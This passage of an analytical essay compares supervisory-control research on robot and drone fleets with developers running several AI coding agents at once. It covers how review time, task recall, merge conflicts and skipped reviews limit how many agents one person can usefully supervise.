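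The time needed to recall a task reduces the fan-out most when runs are short. If every return to an agent added 10 minutes, the low end of Parnin and Rugaber's range, the fan-out would fall from 3.4 to 1.8 for 12-minute runs and from 4.5 to 3.2 for 60-minute runs. Most of the interviewees at Microsoft Research typically had three sessions active, so they either recalled their tasks faster than that, had long runs, or left some sessions idle while they worked on another.

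### Collisions and skipped reviews

Crandall and Cummings state that the robots in their maze study perform independent tasks, so they could treat each extra robot as one more thing to look after. Coding agents' tasks often depend on each other, as Sumner's port and the merge conflicts on GitHub showed. Each extra agent needs looking after too, but its changes may also conflict with those of any agent already running. Three agents make three pairs that could conflict, five make ten, and ten make 45. The usual remedy is to give each agent a separate part of the code, which gets harder as the number of agents rises.

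The other difficulty, shown in the last column of the table, is that a developer who stops reviewing appears to go from 4.5 agents to 31 without any improvement in the agents. Fleet experiments leave much less room for this kind of gain. In the maze, anyone who sent in too many robots and neglected them lost some within eight minutes, which lowered the score. Problems in unread code may appear months later, and someone else may have to fix them. At the firm that asked its engineers to double their output, far more changes went unreviewed, yet the share that developers later reversed barely moved.

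Neglect time, and so any claim about span, depends on the standard of work a person will accept. Yegge and Willison could set different standards for the same agent producing the same code, and would then calculate different fan-outs for it. A developer running 30 agents may have better checks than one running three, or may accept lower-quality work, and readers can't tell which from the number of agents alone.

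### Whether the comparison misleads

There is a good case for leaving drones out of the discussion. A drone that waits for its operator burns fuel, misses its target or flies into danger, so fleet researchers had good reason to treat waiting as the main problem. A paused coding agent loses little except time, so a developer can sensibly start ten agents in the evening and read their work the next day.

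The findings may also be similar partly because the researchers were already looking for supervision. Long and colleagues adapted their ideas of coordination and monitoring from supervisory control theory, and Park and colleagues showed each participant Sheridan's framework. Cummings and Mitchell advised caution in applying their results to other domains, because changing how many times operators had to replan had altered the delays so much.

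The first objection is right about the time lost to waiting, but the developer is still limited by how fast she can review. If ten agents run overnight, she has ten reviews in the morning, and getting them all at once doesn't make her any faster. While she works through them, the branches go out of date and she forgets what she asked for. If she starts another ten that evening before finishing the first ten, the backlog grows.

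The second objection is weaker against accounts from people who weren't using supervisory control theory. OpenAI's engineers complained of forgotten sessions and stalled tasks, and Yegge complained of agents always waiting for input. Both accounts describe delays much like the ones Cummings and Mitchell named years before coding agents existed.

The fleet research is useful here mainly for how it breaks down the problem, and is a poor guide to how many agents a particular developer should run. It separates three things a developer can try to improve: how long an agent can be left alone, how much attention it then needs, and how long it waits for that attention. Much of the excitement about coding agents concerns the first. The calculation above suggests that the second matters more once runs are long. A trial could check this by giving developers agents with longer and longer runs while holding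 the standard of review fixed. If the amount of reviewed work kept rising in proportion to run length, review would not be the limit that the example suggests.
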